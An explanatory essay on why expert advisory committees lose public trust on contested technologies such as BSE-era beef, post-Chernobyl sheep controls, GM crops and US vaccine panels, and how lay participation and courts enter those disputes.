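# How expert advisory bodies lose legitimacy on contested technologies, and how lay members, consensus conferences and public deliberation are used to restore it

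## What do expert advisory bodies do, and where does their legitimacy come from?

An expert advisory body is a committee of specialists that advises a government, an international organisation or a company but does not make the decisions. Governments consult such committees on which vaccines to offer, which pesticides to allow, how much radiation a power station may release and, more recently, what to do about the most capable AI systems. Many of these are contested technologies, meaning that people disagree about values and acceptable risk as well as about facts. The public, or the minister who appointed the committee, can then reject its advice even if its members are excellent scientists. One response has been to bring in people with no training in the subject, either as members of the committee or in separate panels.

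*Towards a Systematic Understanding of How to Institutionally Design Scientific Advisory Committees* (Hoffman, Ottersen and colleagues, 2018) defines a scientific advisory committee as a group with relevant expertise that advises decision-makers and bases its advice mainly on research evidence. A research ethics board looks similar but fails the last condition. Some committees are permanent, while others, according to the European Parliament briefing *Scientific advice for policy-makers in the EU* (EPRS), exist for a limited time to meet one specific need. Typically a minister or an agency sets the committee up, writes its remit, chooses its members and receives its report. The members are rarely involved in what happens next, although Hoffman and colleagues consider that stage the most important one for whether the committee has any effect. They also report that little is known about how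 to design these committees well. A search for systematic reviews on the subject found 1,895 candidates, of which six met the criteria.

### Advice and decision

In September 2021, British ministers had to decide whether to offer a COVID-19 vaccine to every healthy child aged 12 to 15. Their standing panel on vaccines, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), compared the health benefits with the health risks. JCVI (2021) estimated that a million first doses would prevent about 87 hospital admissions and cause 3 to 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle whose long-term course was still uncertain. The committee judged that the benefits slightly outweighed the known harms, but not by enough to support vaccinating everyone in the age group. It said that effects on schooling were outside its remit and that ministers might want to ask the chief medical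 officers about them.

Ministers did ask. Ten days later, in the UK Chief Medical Officers' *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021), the senior doctors of the four UK nations accepted the committee's figures, also considered the harm that disrupted education does to children, and recommended offering a first dose. The two groups of experts reached different conclusions from the same medical figures because they had different remits. Both were only advising, and the officers' letter left ministers free to weigh wider social questions before deciding.

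In practice, an advisory body can come close to making the decision itself. The American counterpart of the British committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency typically follows the advice, according to the Associated Press' *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026), and the resulting recommendations have long guided school vaccine requirements and insurance coverage. Government lawyers could therefore describe the panel in court as purely advisory, even though its influence made its membership important enough to sue over. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the health secretary had replaced the members without following the legal procedure.

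### Trust, and the right to be heard

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a body's competence, honesty and good intentions. Legitimacy is a body's right to advise or decide, accepted even by people who dislike the result. A body often has both, but it can have one without the other. Someone may completely trust a committee of toxicologists on what a chemical does to the liver and still deny that toxicologists should decide how much of it a town has to tolerate.

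Levi (2019), writing about governments in general, argues that trustworthiness may be necessary for people to regard a government as legitimate but is never sufficient. Criminologists have tended not to separate trust from legitimacy. Under the most influential definition in their field, an institution is legitimate if people trust its officials and feel a duty to obey its commands. Jackson and Gau (2015), in *Carving Up Concepts?*, think this definition needs more careful analysis. The duty to obey fits advisers badly, since nobody has a duty to obey advice. The nearest equivalent is probably a willingness to let the advice count in a decision that may go against you. Fjørtoft and Michailidou, in *What drives public acceptance of expert agencies?*, concluded after the experience of the pandemic that expertise alone does not secure this willingness.

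Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources, which Schmidt and Wood (2019) set out for the institutions of the European Union in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens have a say and whether the government responds to them. Output legitimacy depends on whether the policy works. Throughput legitimacy depends on the process in between, which Schmidt and Wood judge by how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open it is.

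These sources of legitimacy differ in whether they can compensate for one another. Scholars often assume that good results can make up for thin participation, or wide participation for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that a fair process cannot make up for either, though a bad process can throw doubt on both. This is awkward for an advisory committee, because process is the source most nearly under its control. Its members are unelected, and the consequences of its advice on a new technology may take years to show.

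Countries also differ in what they expect of their experts. Sheila Jasanoff's *Judgment Under Siege* (2005) compares the United States, Britain and Germany. Americans tend to defend a committee by citing the quality of its science and the professional standing of its members. The British give more weight to a member's record of public service and reputation for sound judgement. Germans expect a committee to include every relevant viewpoint, which can leave citizens no room to intervene afterwards. Jasanoff found no systematic way for the wider public to hold experts to account in any of the three countries. In Italy, Galanti (2023) found that policymakers designed education committees to gain scientific, bureaucratic or political legitimacy as they needed it, although a decision required more than one kind to win consent.

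### Questions science can ask but not answer

The traditional justification for expert advice is a division of labour in which scientists supply the facts and politicians choose the ends. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, thought this too simple. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he described "trans-scientific" questions, which look factual and can be stated in the language of science, but which science cannot answer.

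His best-known example is low-dose radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which is close to the yearly exposure that regulators of the time considered acceptable, should raise the rate by half a percent. Checking this directly at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60 per cent confidence would take 195 million, because an increase that small can't be distinguished from chance variation in smaller groups. A regulator who wants to know whether the permitted dose is harmful therefore has to extrapolate from high doses, and how to extrapolate is a matter of judgement.

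He found a clearer contrast in reactor safety. Experts agree that if every safety rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, catastrophe would follow unless the designers had added other countermeasures. That is a matter of science, but whether all the rods could ever fail together is a trans-scientific question, on which qualified people disagree.

Weinberg stretched the term "trans-science" to cover the behaviour of individuals, which he thought too variable to predict, and choices about which research deserves money, which are matters of value. A correspondent in the same journal, in a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Committees face both kinds of question. As the British vaccine committee said, more data could narrow the uncertainty about the long-term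 course of vaccine-related myocarditis, but data cannot settle how many missed school days a rare heart inflammation is worth.

Weinberg thought scientists still had a duty in these debates to make clear where science ends, but that they did this badly. In the dispute over low-level radiation, for example, neither critics nor defenders of the nuclear industry would admit that the question was unresolvable. He wanted the trans-scientific part of a debate to go to hearings where opposing experts face cross-examination, and choices of value to be left to ordinary politics. He also thought the public had a right to take part and that its involvement had done some good. American reactors had more safety systems than Soviet ones, and he attributed this partly to open debate, though he acknowledged that an influential American advisory committee on reactor safety might explain the difference instead.

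### Who draws the line

According to Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch: Science Advisers as Policymakers* (1990), advisers and the people around them draw the boundary between science and policy in the course of giving advice, rather than finding it fixed in advance. Jasanoff later summarised this as the book's central finding in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*. It challenges the assumption behind telling scientists to mark where science ends, which is that the boundary already exists for an honest expert to find.

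During the American fight over cancer-causing chemicals in the 1970s and 1980s, regulators had to act before harm appeared. They therefore cautiously assumed that no dose was safe, that risk at high doses extended in a straight line down to low ones, and that humans were as vulnerable as the most sensitive test animal. Industry called these assumptions unscientific and demanded peer review by outside experts. Nearly everyone agreed that someone should review the science, but they disagreed about who should do it, what the reviewers should look at and how to organise the review. Each answer would have moved some choices out of "policy" and into "science", or back again.

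An influential 1983 National Research Council report tried to separate risk assessment, a technical job, from risk management, which includes economic and social factors. But Jasanoff notes that the report's own background studies found value judgements in risk assessment too. Twenty years later, the White House budget office proposed to supervise the peer review of 200 or more regulatory documents a year. The office presented this as quality control, but Jasanoff, who submitted comments against the plan, saw it as a transfer of power from the agencies to the White House.

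The committees she studied worked best when they met standards of political legitimacy as well as technical ones, though she does not conclude that expert advice is merely politics. Participants were most satisfied when they could negotiate the technical and value questions together and the advisers were answerable to the people their judgements affected. But participants' satisfaction does not show whether anyone who did not take part accepted the outcome.

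### The paradox of scientific advice

If expert advice involves value judgements throughout, a committee could try to minimise them or make them openly and well. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) that the committee would lose something it needs either way.

She begins with what a democracy expects of its advisers. They should be neutral, meaning that they avoid judgements about moral and political values, and useful, meaning that they help the government set and reach its goals. But useful advice requires value judgements at nearly every step. Observations never prove a generalisation outright, so a committee asked whether masks reduce the spread of a virus must decide when the evidence is sufficient, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. In early 2020, understating the effect of masks risked more infections, while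 overstating it risked stripping hospitals of supplies. Words such as "harm", "damage" and "risk" also involve value judgements, because they condemn a change as well as describe it, but a report that listed only the chemical changes in a lake would leave most readers unable to tell whether the lake was safe. Summarising a thousand pages in ten also requires a judgement about what is important.

If the members do make these judgements, their advice becomes more useful, but anyone who would have weighed things differently has a reason to call them partisan. Pamuk argues that American health officials did this with masks. In February and March 2020 they firmly told the public not to buy them, without mentioning the scientific disagreement or the trade-off they had made on everyone's behalf. When they reversed the advice in April, the new message did not take hold, though she also blames President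 Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary.

If advisers instead report only what is beyond reasonable doubt, they leave out improbable outcomes, which can matter a great deal. An outcome's weight in a decision is its probability multiplied by how good or bad it would be, so a one-in-a-million event that a person considers a million times worse than a sore arm weighs as much as a certain sore arm. Pamuk suggests that some parents who refuse vaccines may be reasoning in roughly this way. They have not necessarily misunderstood the science, and a committee that omits the rare injury as negligible gives them a reason to distrust its motives, though she thinks their refusal shows a failure of solidarity.

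One document from the UK's Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation shows both problems. The committee left schooling out of its calculation, so ministers had to seek an answer elsewhere. But it also stated that the UK public places a higher relative value on safety than on benefits in childhood immunisation, which is a value judgement on the public's behalf.

Pamuk considers the main proposals for a committee that could avoid this problem and finds fault with each. Scientists might follow their own conscience and, for example, stress the danger of a suspected air pollutant because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Pamuk replies that this example is persuasive because society already agrees roughly how to trade lives against costs, and there may be no such agreement about a new technology. Scientists might instead try to apply the public's values, but it usually takes political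 argument to establish what those values are. Or the appointing minister might choose members who represent the different perspectives in society, but a small group of highly educated specialists cannot do that convincingly. The minister would also need to know in advance which perspectives matter, and on a new technology that is part of what the committee is meant to find out.

She concludes that the committee cannot solve the problem alone, and that its work needs scrutiny from a wider public. Her argument is conceptual, and she uses cases to illustrate it, not to test it. It allows that a committee can be useful and look neutral at the same time where values are more or less settled, so the paradox is most severe for contested technologies.

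### Bringing in laypeople

Governments, parliaments and research bodies have tried several ways of adding judgement from outside the profession. A lay member sits on an expert committee but has no professional expertise in its subject. A lay panel consists only of non-specialists, who question experts and reach their own conclusions. A consensus conference is a Danish procedure in which a lay panel of about 15 people sets the questions, examines experts in public and writes an agreed report. A citizens' assembly is a larger lay panel that meets over several days or weekends. Its members, often 40 to 150 people, are chosen by lot to match the population.

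## Why do expert bodies lose public trust when a technology is contested?

Governments would have little reason to bring in laypeople if committees of specialists kept the public's confidence unaided. Five conditions recur in accounts of committees that lost it:

- The committee presents a value choice as a finding. Someone who would have chosen differently learns that there was a choice, and has reason to wonder what else the findings contain.
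- The committee, or a minister speaking for it, overstates how certain the science is, and events prove the statement wrong. People then discount the next assurance too, even if it is sound.
- Members or their sponsors have a stake in the answer that they have not declared or kept in check. Most people cannot test the science, so they judge its source, and a hidden stake counts against everything the source has told them.
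- The remit leaves out what people care about. If ministers ask only whether a GM crop is safe to eat, the committee has no answer for someone who objects to a company owning the seed.
- People outside the committee know something relevant that its members do not. The advice fails in a way those people could have predicted, and they conclude that the experts were mistaken and were not listening either.

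Two British cases from the 1980s and 1990s show how these conditions work in practice, usually several at once.

### BSE and the missing caveat

BSE, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy, is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets first identified in November 1986. It spread through the industrial practice of feeding cattle with meal made from the remains of other animals. In 1988 the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a small working party on the disease and any danger it posed to people.

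The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. It based its optimism on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. The best guess at the time was that cattle had caught scrapie from their feed. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for some two centuries without apparent harm, so the working party reasoned that eating cattle with the disease would probably be harmless too.

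Ministers spent the next seven years telling people that beef was safe. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Stephen Dorrell, a later health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" but eventually admitted that this was a mistake, according to the BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000).

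On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the House of Commons that doctors had found a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten unusually young patients. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before 1989, when ministers banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food. The new form killed 178 people, and the authorities slaughtered more than four million cattle, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

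A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, a senior judge, spent 30 months examining the official response to BSE up to the day of Dorrell's announcement. In the report of the BSE Inquiry (2000), Phillips and his two colleagues found that the people handling the disease could see, objectively, that there might be a risk to humans, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen" (quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*). The inquiry did not conclude that ministers had lied. The government sincerely thought the danger was remote and, fearing an alarmist overreaction, ran what amounted to a campaign of reassurance.

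For years, officials and ministers cited the Southwood working party as if it had established scientifically that the risk to people from BSE was remote, when it had offered a provisional opinion based on thin evidence. They repeated its view that harm to human health was "most unlikely" but left out its warning that the implications would be "extremely serious" if that view was wrong. The warning mattered more for policy, and without it the low probability seemed to justify carrying on as before.

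The omission also had practical effects. The inquiry found that the government had not explained the possible danger to the people responsible for enforcing its precautions. Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in 2001, told the Commons that Phillips had identified significant failures of enforcement, which a political preference for deregulation made worse. He added that ministers had known since February 1988 that civil servants were worried about human health, but had not told the public (Hansard, 2001).

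The Independent reports that Phillips and his colleagues found that committees themselves had repeatedly watered down their assessments of risk for fear of alarming people, and advised that they should never do so. The newspaper also reports their judgement that the scrapie theory was a reasonable deduction but wrong, and that it had given unwarranted reassurance. Part of the failure was therefore an ordinary scientific error that no rule about candour would have prevented. *The Lancet*'s "The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD" interpreted the inquiry as blaming departments, committees and systems of communication more than individuals.

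The inquiry had access to official papers and to the people who wrote them, so it is good evidence of how a committee's caveat can fail to reach the public. It is weaker evidence about trust, because it did not study public opinion, although Phillips's conclusion that people felt betrayed in March 1996 is very plausible.

### What the sheep farmers knew

The Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in April 1986, a few months before vets identified BSE. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the accident onto the British uplands. The government at first said there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and on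 24 July it made the ban indefinite. Across the United Kingdom, the restrictions initially covered 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency.

Nisbet explains the calculation behind the three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve their contamination about every 12 days. At that rate, an animal at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram drops to about 450 in three weeks if it takes in no more caesium. The scientists assumed it wouldn't, because research on lowland soils had shown that clay binds caesium, which keeps it out of the grass. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and plant roots take it up, so the lambs kept eating it.

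The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), drew on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers about their experience of all this. The farmers had not known about the soil chemistry either, but they knew hill farming, and much of the official advice made no sense to them. Officials told them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until the animals' caesium levels fell. Valley grass is so scarce that, as one farmer put it, the pasture would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Some farmers who followed the advice and waited then lost compensation because they had not sold within the set period. One farmer recalled an official suggesting that the sheep might eat imported fodder such as straw, but he had never heard of a sheep even looking at straw.

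The clearest example is a field trial of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on plots at different concentrations and fenced sheep into each plot to compare the results. The farmers pointed out that these sheep were used to roaming open fells and would lose condition in an enclosure, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given.

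By then many farmers had also stopped believing the experts about where the caesium came from. The Sellafield nuclear complex, formerly called Windscale, stands on the coast below the fells. A reactor there caught fire in 1957, and the authorities kept the details secret for decades. Scientists said they could tell Chernobyl caesium from Sellafield caesium by the ratio of two forms of the element, one of which decays much faster than the other. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. On this evidence the scientists ruled out Sellafield completely. They later accepted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

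When Wynne and colleagues asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many answered by talking about the fire. They were explaining that the same institutions had misled them before, though the interviewers at first thought they had missed the question. Some farmers had also asked the ministry for measurements from the fells before 1986, to test its claim that the hills had been clean. The ministry sent figures from after Chernobyl, and then earlier figures from the coastal strip. No one had taken measurements on the high ground. Whether the farmers saw this as a cover-up or as negligence, it gave them no reason to trust the ministry.

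Watching the science being done also weakened the farmers' trust. One farmer described a session in which 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the operator tested them again and got the number down to three. A scientist would probably see this as normal error in measuring an animal that jumps about, but the official statements the farmer had heard left no room for error.

The last restrictions, on 327 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria, ended on 1 June 2012, after 26 years.

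### Would a better-informed public have been more trusting?

A rival explanation is that people distrust experts because they do not understand science. Critics call this the deficit model because it attributes distrust to a deficit of public knowledge. It implies that the remedy is more education and clearer explanation. Wynne thought this idea lay behind much of the interest in public understanding of science at the time, including an influential 1985 Royal Society report.

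Limited understanding of science may explain some of this distrust. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book modelled on the Cumbrian study, concluded from the book's interviews that local people had great difficulty with science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. On this reading, their suspicion is unsurprising and not especially wise. Wynne also concedes that some farmers probably expected more of science than it could deliver in an emergency. A few of their theories, such as the idea that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers was marking out the contaminated hillsides, went well beyond the evidence.

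The deficit model does not explain why the same farmers, with the same knowledge of radioecology, trusted some scientists and not others. Nisbet describes how the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research centre based in the area, gained a reputation for plain speaking and independence. Its scientists sometimes stayed on farms for days and talked about their work, including what they were unsure of. The farmers came to trust them but continued to distrust the ministry.

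A large international survey also suggests that distrust of scientists does not come mainly from ignorance. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Graduates trusted scientists only very slightly more than other people did (the standardised coefficient was 0.035, where zero means no relationship), and in most countries there was little or no credible evidence of any link. Among the 51 countries with scores from international science tests, trust was not credibly higher where pupils scored better.

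These results are evidence against a simple version of the deficit model, but they do not disprove it. A law degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about gene editing, and a country's average test score is an even worse one. People who understand a particular technology well might still judge its regulators differently from people who don't. But the results give governments little reason to expect that general science education will restore trust in their advisers.

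Wynne's own explanation goes beyond trust. He argues that people judge advice as part of their relationship with whoever gives it, and that the farmers felt the experts were treating their skill and way of life as worthless. From the interviews he drew seven questions that laypeople ask of science, including whether its predictions come true, whether scientists take account of other people's knowledge and accept criticism, and whom the scientists work for. These are sensible questions for someone who cannot check the chemistry. The claim that the farmers were defending their identity is harder to test, because almost any reaction to an outsider's advice could be described that way.

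### Has trust in science fallen?

Cologna and colleagues found no crisis of trust in science as a whole, which is often what people mean by a crisis of trust in experts. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country's average was low. About a fifth of respondents disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy.

Scores differed across the four parts of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. Competence scored highest, at 4.02, and 78 per cent of respondents thought scientists were qualified to do important research. Integrity and good intentions scored close to 3.6, and 57 per cent believed that most scientists are honest. Openness scored lowest, at 3.33, and only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. The public's doubts are therefore mostly about whether scientists listen and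 whose interests they serve, and an advisory committee cannot settle those doubts by appointing more distinguished members.

A single survey cannot show whether trust is rising or falling. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites research that found declines in France, Italy and the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also cites a finding that only 18 per cent of the world's population had high trust in scientists in 2018, which is compatible with an average of 3.62 if most people trust scientists moderately and few trust them strongly. Trust also varies a good deal within Europe. In *Outsciencing the scientists*, which compares seven European countries, the odds that a respondent trusted scientists were 41 per cent higher in Sweden than in France, and 61 per cent lower in Ukraine than in France.

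None of these surveys covered specific committees, and general trust doesn't reliably show how people see a particular public body. Across 65 countries, Cologna and colleagues found no credible correlation between trust in scientists and trust in the national government. Someone can think well of scientists but badly of the ministry that employs them, as many Cumbrian farmers did. The fight over the American vaccine committee is also about one panel's membership more than about science in general. The evidence that particular institutions lose trust over particular episodes is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general collapse.

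Surveys may also miss distrust until an event brings it out. The hill farmers had said little against Sellafield before 1986, and afterwards they still would not share their suspicions with the media, partly because relatives and neighbours worked at the site. Wynne thought an attitude survey could easily have recorded them as "don't knows". A government that took their silence for acceptance would have been surprised by how suddenly they seemed to lose trust.

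### How strong is the case for each condition?

Overstated certainty is the best-supported explanation for lost trust. It did harm in both British cases, and the evidence comes from two very different sources, an official inquiry with access to documents and interviews on farms. The contrast between the ministry and the local institute is also close to a natural comparison, but the institute's scientists were neighbours and independent of the government, so candour can't explain all of the difference in trust. The main weakness of this evidence is selection bias. A committee that exaggerated its confidence and turned out to be right would not have led to a public inquiry, so nobody can tell from these cases how often exaggeration leaves trust intact.

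The evidence that people outside a committee hold relevant knowledge is vivid, but almost all of it comes from Cumbria. Nisbet retells the story more than 30 years later, relying on Wynne's work for the early period and adding what happened once officials did consult. In 1997 radiation scientists, farmers, conservation bodies and others discussed alternatives to the controls, such as dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb. Many options failed because they would have harmed protected landscapes or the lamb's natural image, problems that measuring caesium would not have revealed. Working together improved relations with local officials and independent scientists but did not repair trust in central government.

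The survey offers some support for the idea that a narrow remit reduces trust, if research priorities are a fair proxy for a committee's remit. Respondents wanted scientists to give more priority to health, energy and especially poverty than they thought scientists were giving. Those who saw a smaller shortfall trusted scientists more. But trust could be the cause rather than the effect, since people who already trust scientists may assume that scientists are working on the right things. The British vaccine committee's exclusion of schooling in 2021 is an example of a gap left by a remit, but it doesn't show that anybody trusted the committee less as a result.

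The effect of experts' interests is harder to assess because suspicion alone can reduce trust. The Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and food safety, which invited doubt about its advice on beef. The Phillips inquiry nevertheless concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers. In Cumbria, farmers suspected the opposite bias, that the government wanted to undermine hill farming. Both cases suggest that people look closely at whom an expert works for, but neither shows how much a declaration of interests would have reassured them.

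The claim that people lose trust when experts pass off value choices as findings rests mostly on argument and on single episodes such as the American advice on masks. The sheep controls offer a rough test. Many people thought lamb became unsafe above the limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram, but Wearne told the Food Standards Agency's board in 2012 that the limit had never marked that point. Officials had used it after the accident to cap consumers' radiation dose, which meant choosing how much protection was enough. By 2012, even people who ate a lot of lamb from the affected farms would receive at most about 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Several farmers, mostly Welsh, still opposed lifting the controls because shoppers might hear that some lamb was over the limit and stop buying it. Prime-time national television covered the plan to lift them, and the agency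 received no adverse comment from consumers.

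## How do contested decisions end up with politicians and judges?

An advisory body cannot enforce its advice, so people who reject the advice can bypass the body. A minister can overrule the committee or appoint a different one. An elected government can refuse to act on the advice or pass a new law. Opponents without that kind of power can sue. None of this is improper in itself, but politicians and judges have their own rules about what counts as a reason, and they often end up answering a different question from the one people were arguing about.

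When a minister overrules a committee, its advice stays on the record and critics can cite it against the minister. A minister who replaces the members can get different advice and then follow it, so fights over membership can become more bitter than fights over any single recommendation.

### GM crops and the votes nobody wins

In the European Union, scientists and governments share the work of approving genetically modified (GM) crops. The European Food Safety Authority assesses whether a crop is safe, the European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. Since 2014, a draft has needed the support of at least 55 per cent of the states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Rejecting it requires the same majority, and abstentions count towards neither side. If the vote is inconclusive, the same governments vote again in an appeal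 committee. If that vote is also inconclusive, the decision goes back to the Commission.

For two decades, the Commission has usually had to decide alone after the safety authority has given a favourable opinion and governments have split, with some voting yes, others voting no and a few large ones abstaining.

Approval of an insect-resistant maize called 1507 stalled in this way for years. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have it grown in Europe, and the safety authority repeatedly supported it. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. When ministers discussed the maize in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it and five supported it, but 19 were not enough to reject it under the weighted voting of the time. That left the decision to the Commission, which did not approve the crop.

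Many of these governments were worried about more than safety, but the procedure was built around safety, so voting no was the obvious way to register any other objection. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that a country could ban cultivation on its own territory for other reasons, such as land use, farm policy or the economic effects on other growers. Seventeen countries and four regions, in Belgium and the United Kingdom, soon did so. Governments still disagreed, but they had less need to agree, because Spain could go on growing GM maize while France banned it. National bans are harder to apply to food that crosses borders, and later that year the European Parliament rejected a similar proposal for imported GM food and animal feed.

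### What a challenger needs in court

A judge will not hear a case merely because a committee gave bad advice. In the United States, a challenger needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court could do something about. The challenger must also point to a legal rule that officials broke and ask for a remedy the court has the power to grant.

The most specific rule for advisory bodies is in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). Congress passed it because federal committees were multiplying and it was hard to see who sat on them or how they worked. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in relation to the committee's job. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints members. The Act does not require equal numbers for each side. A federal appeals court accepted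 in 2020 that an agency can strike many different balances, and that judges should ask only whether the one it chose is fair given the committee's task.

The other rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the action must be reasonable and reasonably explained. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons. The rule applies only to final actions with legal consequences, so challengers usually sue the agency that used the advice rather than challenge the advice itself.

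Because lawsuits can take years, challengers often ask for a temporary order at the start. The judge considers whether they are likely to win, whether they will suffer irreparable harm without the order, and how it would affect the other side and the public interest. Courts issued the rulings on frost bacteria and vaccines described below at this early stage, so they concern what the challengers would probably prove.

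### The frost bacteria

In September 1982 two scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes, tomatoes and beans. The natural bacteria help frost form on leaves. The altered bacteria did not, and the scientists hoped these would protect the crops by crowding out the natural ones. No one had yet carried out an NIH-approved release of engineered organisms into the open environment.

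NIH consulted its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had some lay members. In October 1982 the committee asked about the number of sites, missing information and possible effects on rainfall, then supported the test by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. The director of NIH postponed his approval. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour in April 1983, and the director approved the test.

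Three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In May 1984, a judge stopped the test about a week before it was due to begin.

The appeals court upheld that part of the judge's order. In *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler*, Wright (1985) explained that the committee had not adequately considered the possible spread of the bacteria. Its minutes covered the subject in one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. The sentence said that insects or air might carry some bacteria to nearby sites, but that the numbers would be very small and their survival limited. The minutes contained nothing about what the survivors might do, although NIH had named the spread of engineered organisms as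 a possible hazard in 1976, when it still banned such releases. The committee's unanimous vote did not satisfy the court, which was looking for the reasons behind the decision.

In a narrow ruling, Wright and his colleagues kept the ban on this one test until NIH had assessed it properly, but lifted the lower court's ban on approving other releases. They did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. They also declined to make NIH study its whole programme of releases at once, though they told it to consider doing so. That June, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, another judge relied on the ruling when he refused to stop NIH from reviewing proposals by private companies. In 1986 a court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for a test of engineered bacteria, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Lindow's group finally ran its own test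 in 1987.

One appeal judge, MacKinnon, agreed with the result but was clearly irritated by the case. He understood why experts had voted 19 to 0 to release organisms much like those already in the fields. He thought the real purpose of the environmental assessment was to calm a public easily frightened by new science. He also pointed out that the challengers had delayed a promising experiment by sending no comments when NIH invited them.

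His complaint about timing is reasonable, since an objection in 1982 might have produced the missing analysis without a lawsuit. But it might also have failed, because an outsider's letter would not have given the NIH committee more expertise or authority. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1984 that the committee lacked both the expertise and the jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards adequately.

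### Kennedy replaces the vaccine committee

In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime campaigner against vaccines, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. He did not consult ACIP, the agency's vaccine panel. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he announced the first replacements.

Kennedy called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", Owermohle and colleagues report. His department said the change would restore public trust in vaccines. Some of his supporters also thought the old panel was one-sided. Siri argues in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit* that its members cared almost exclusively about promoting vaccines, while some of the new members also cared about safety.

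The new panel voted to remove the preservative thimerosal from flu vaccines and to leave COVID-19 vaccination to individual decisions. It also voted 8 to 3 to recommend individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccine for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026, the administration bypassed even this panel when the head of the CDC, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11. He acted on the recommendation of three other health officials, after discussions with counterparts in Japan, Germany and Denmark.

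The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, and they added complaints as the changes came. Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (16 March 2026) gave them most of what they had asked for. On standing, he held that doctors, patients and others directly affected by a committee's work suffer an injury if its membership is not fairly balanced.

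ACIP's charter calls for people who know about immunisation, vaccine research or vaccine safety, but Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He did not doubt that the others, who included a psychiatrist, a heart specialist and a transplant surgeon, were experts in their own fields. The selection process also counted against Kennedy. It had traditionally taken about two years and included a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and checks for conflicts of interest. This time it took less than four months, even on a generous estimate, and the government did not explain why it had dropped the usual steps.

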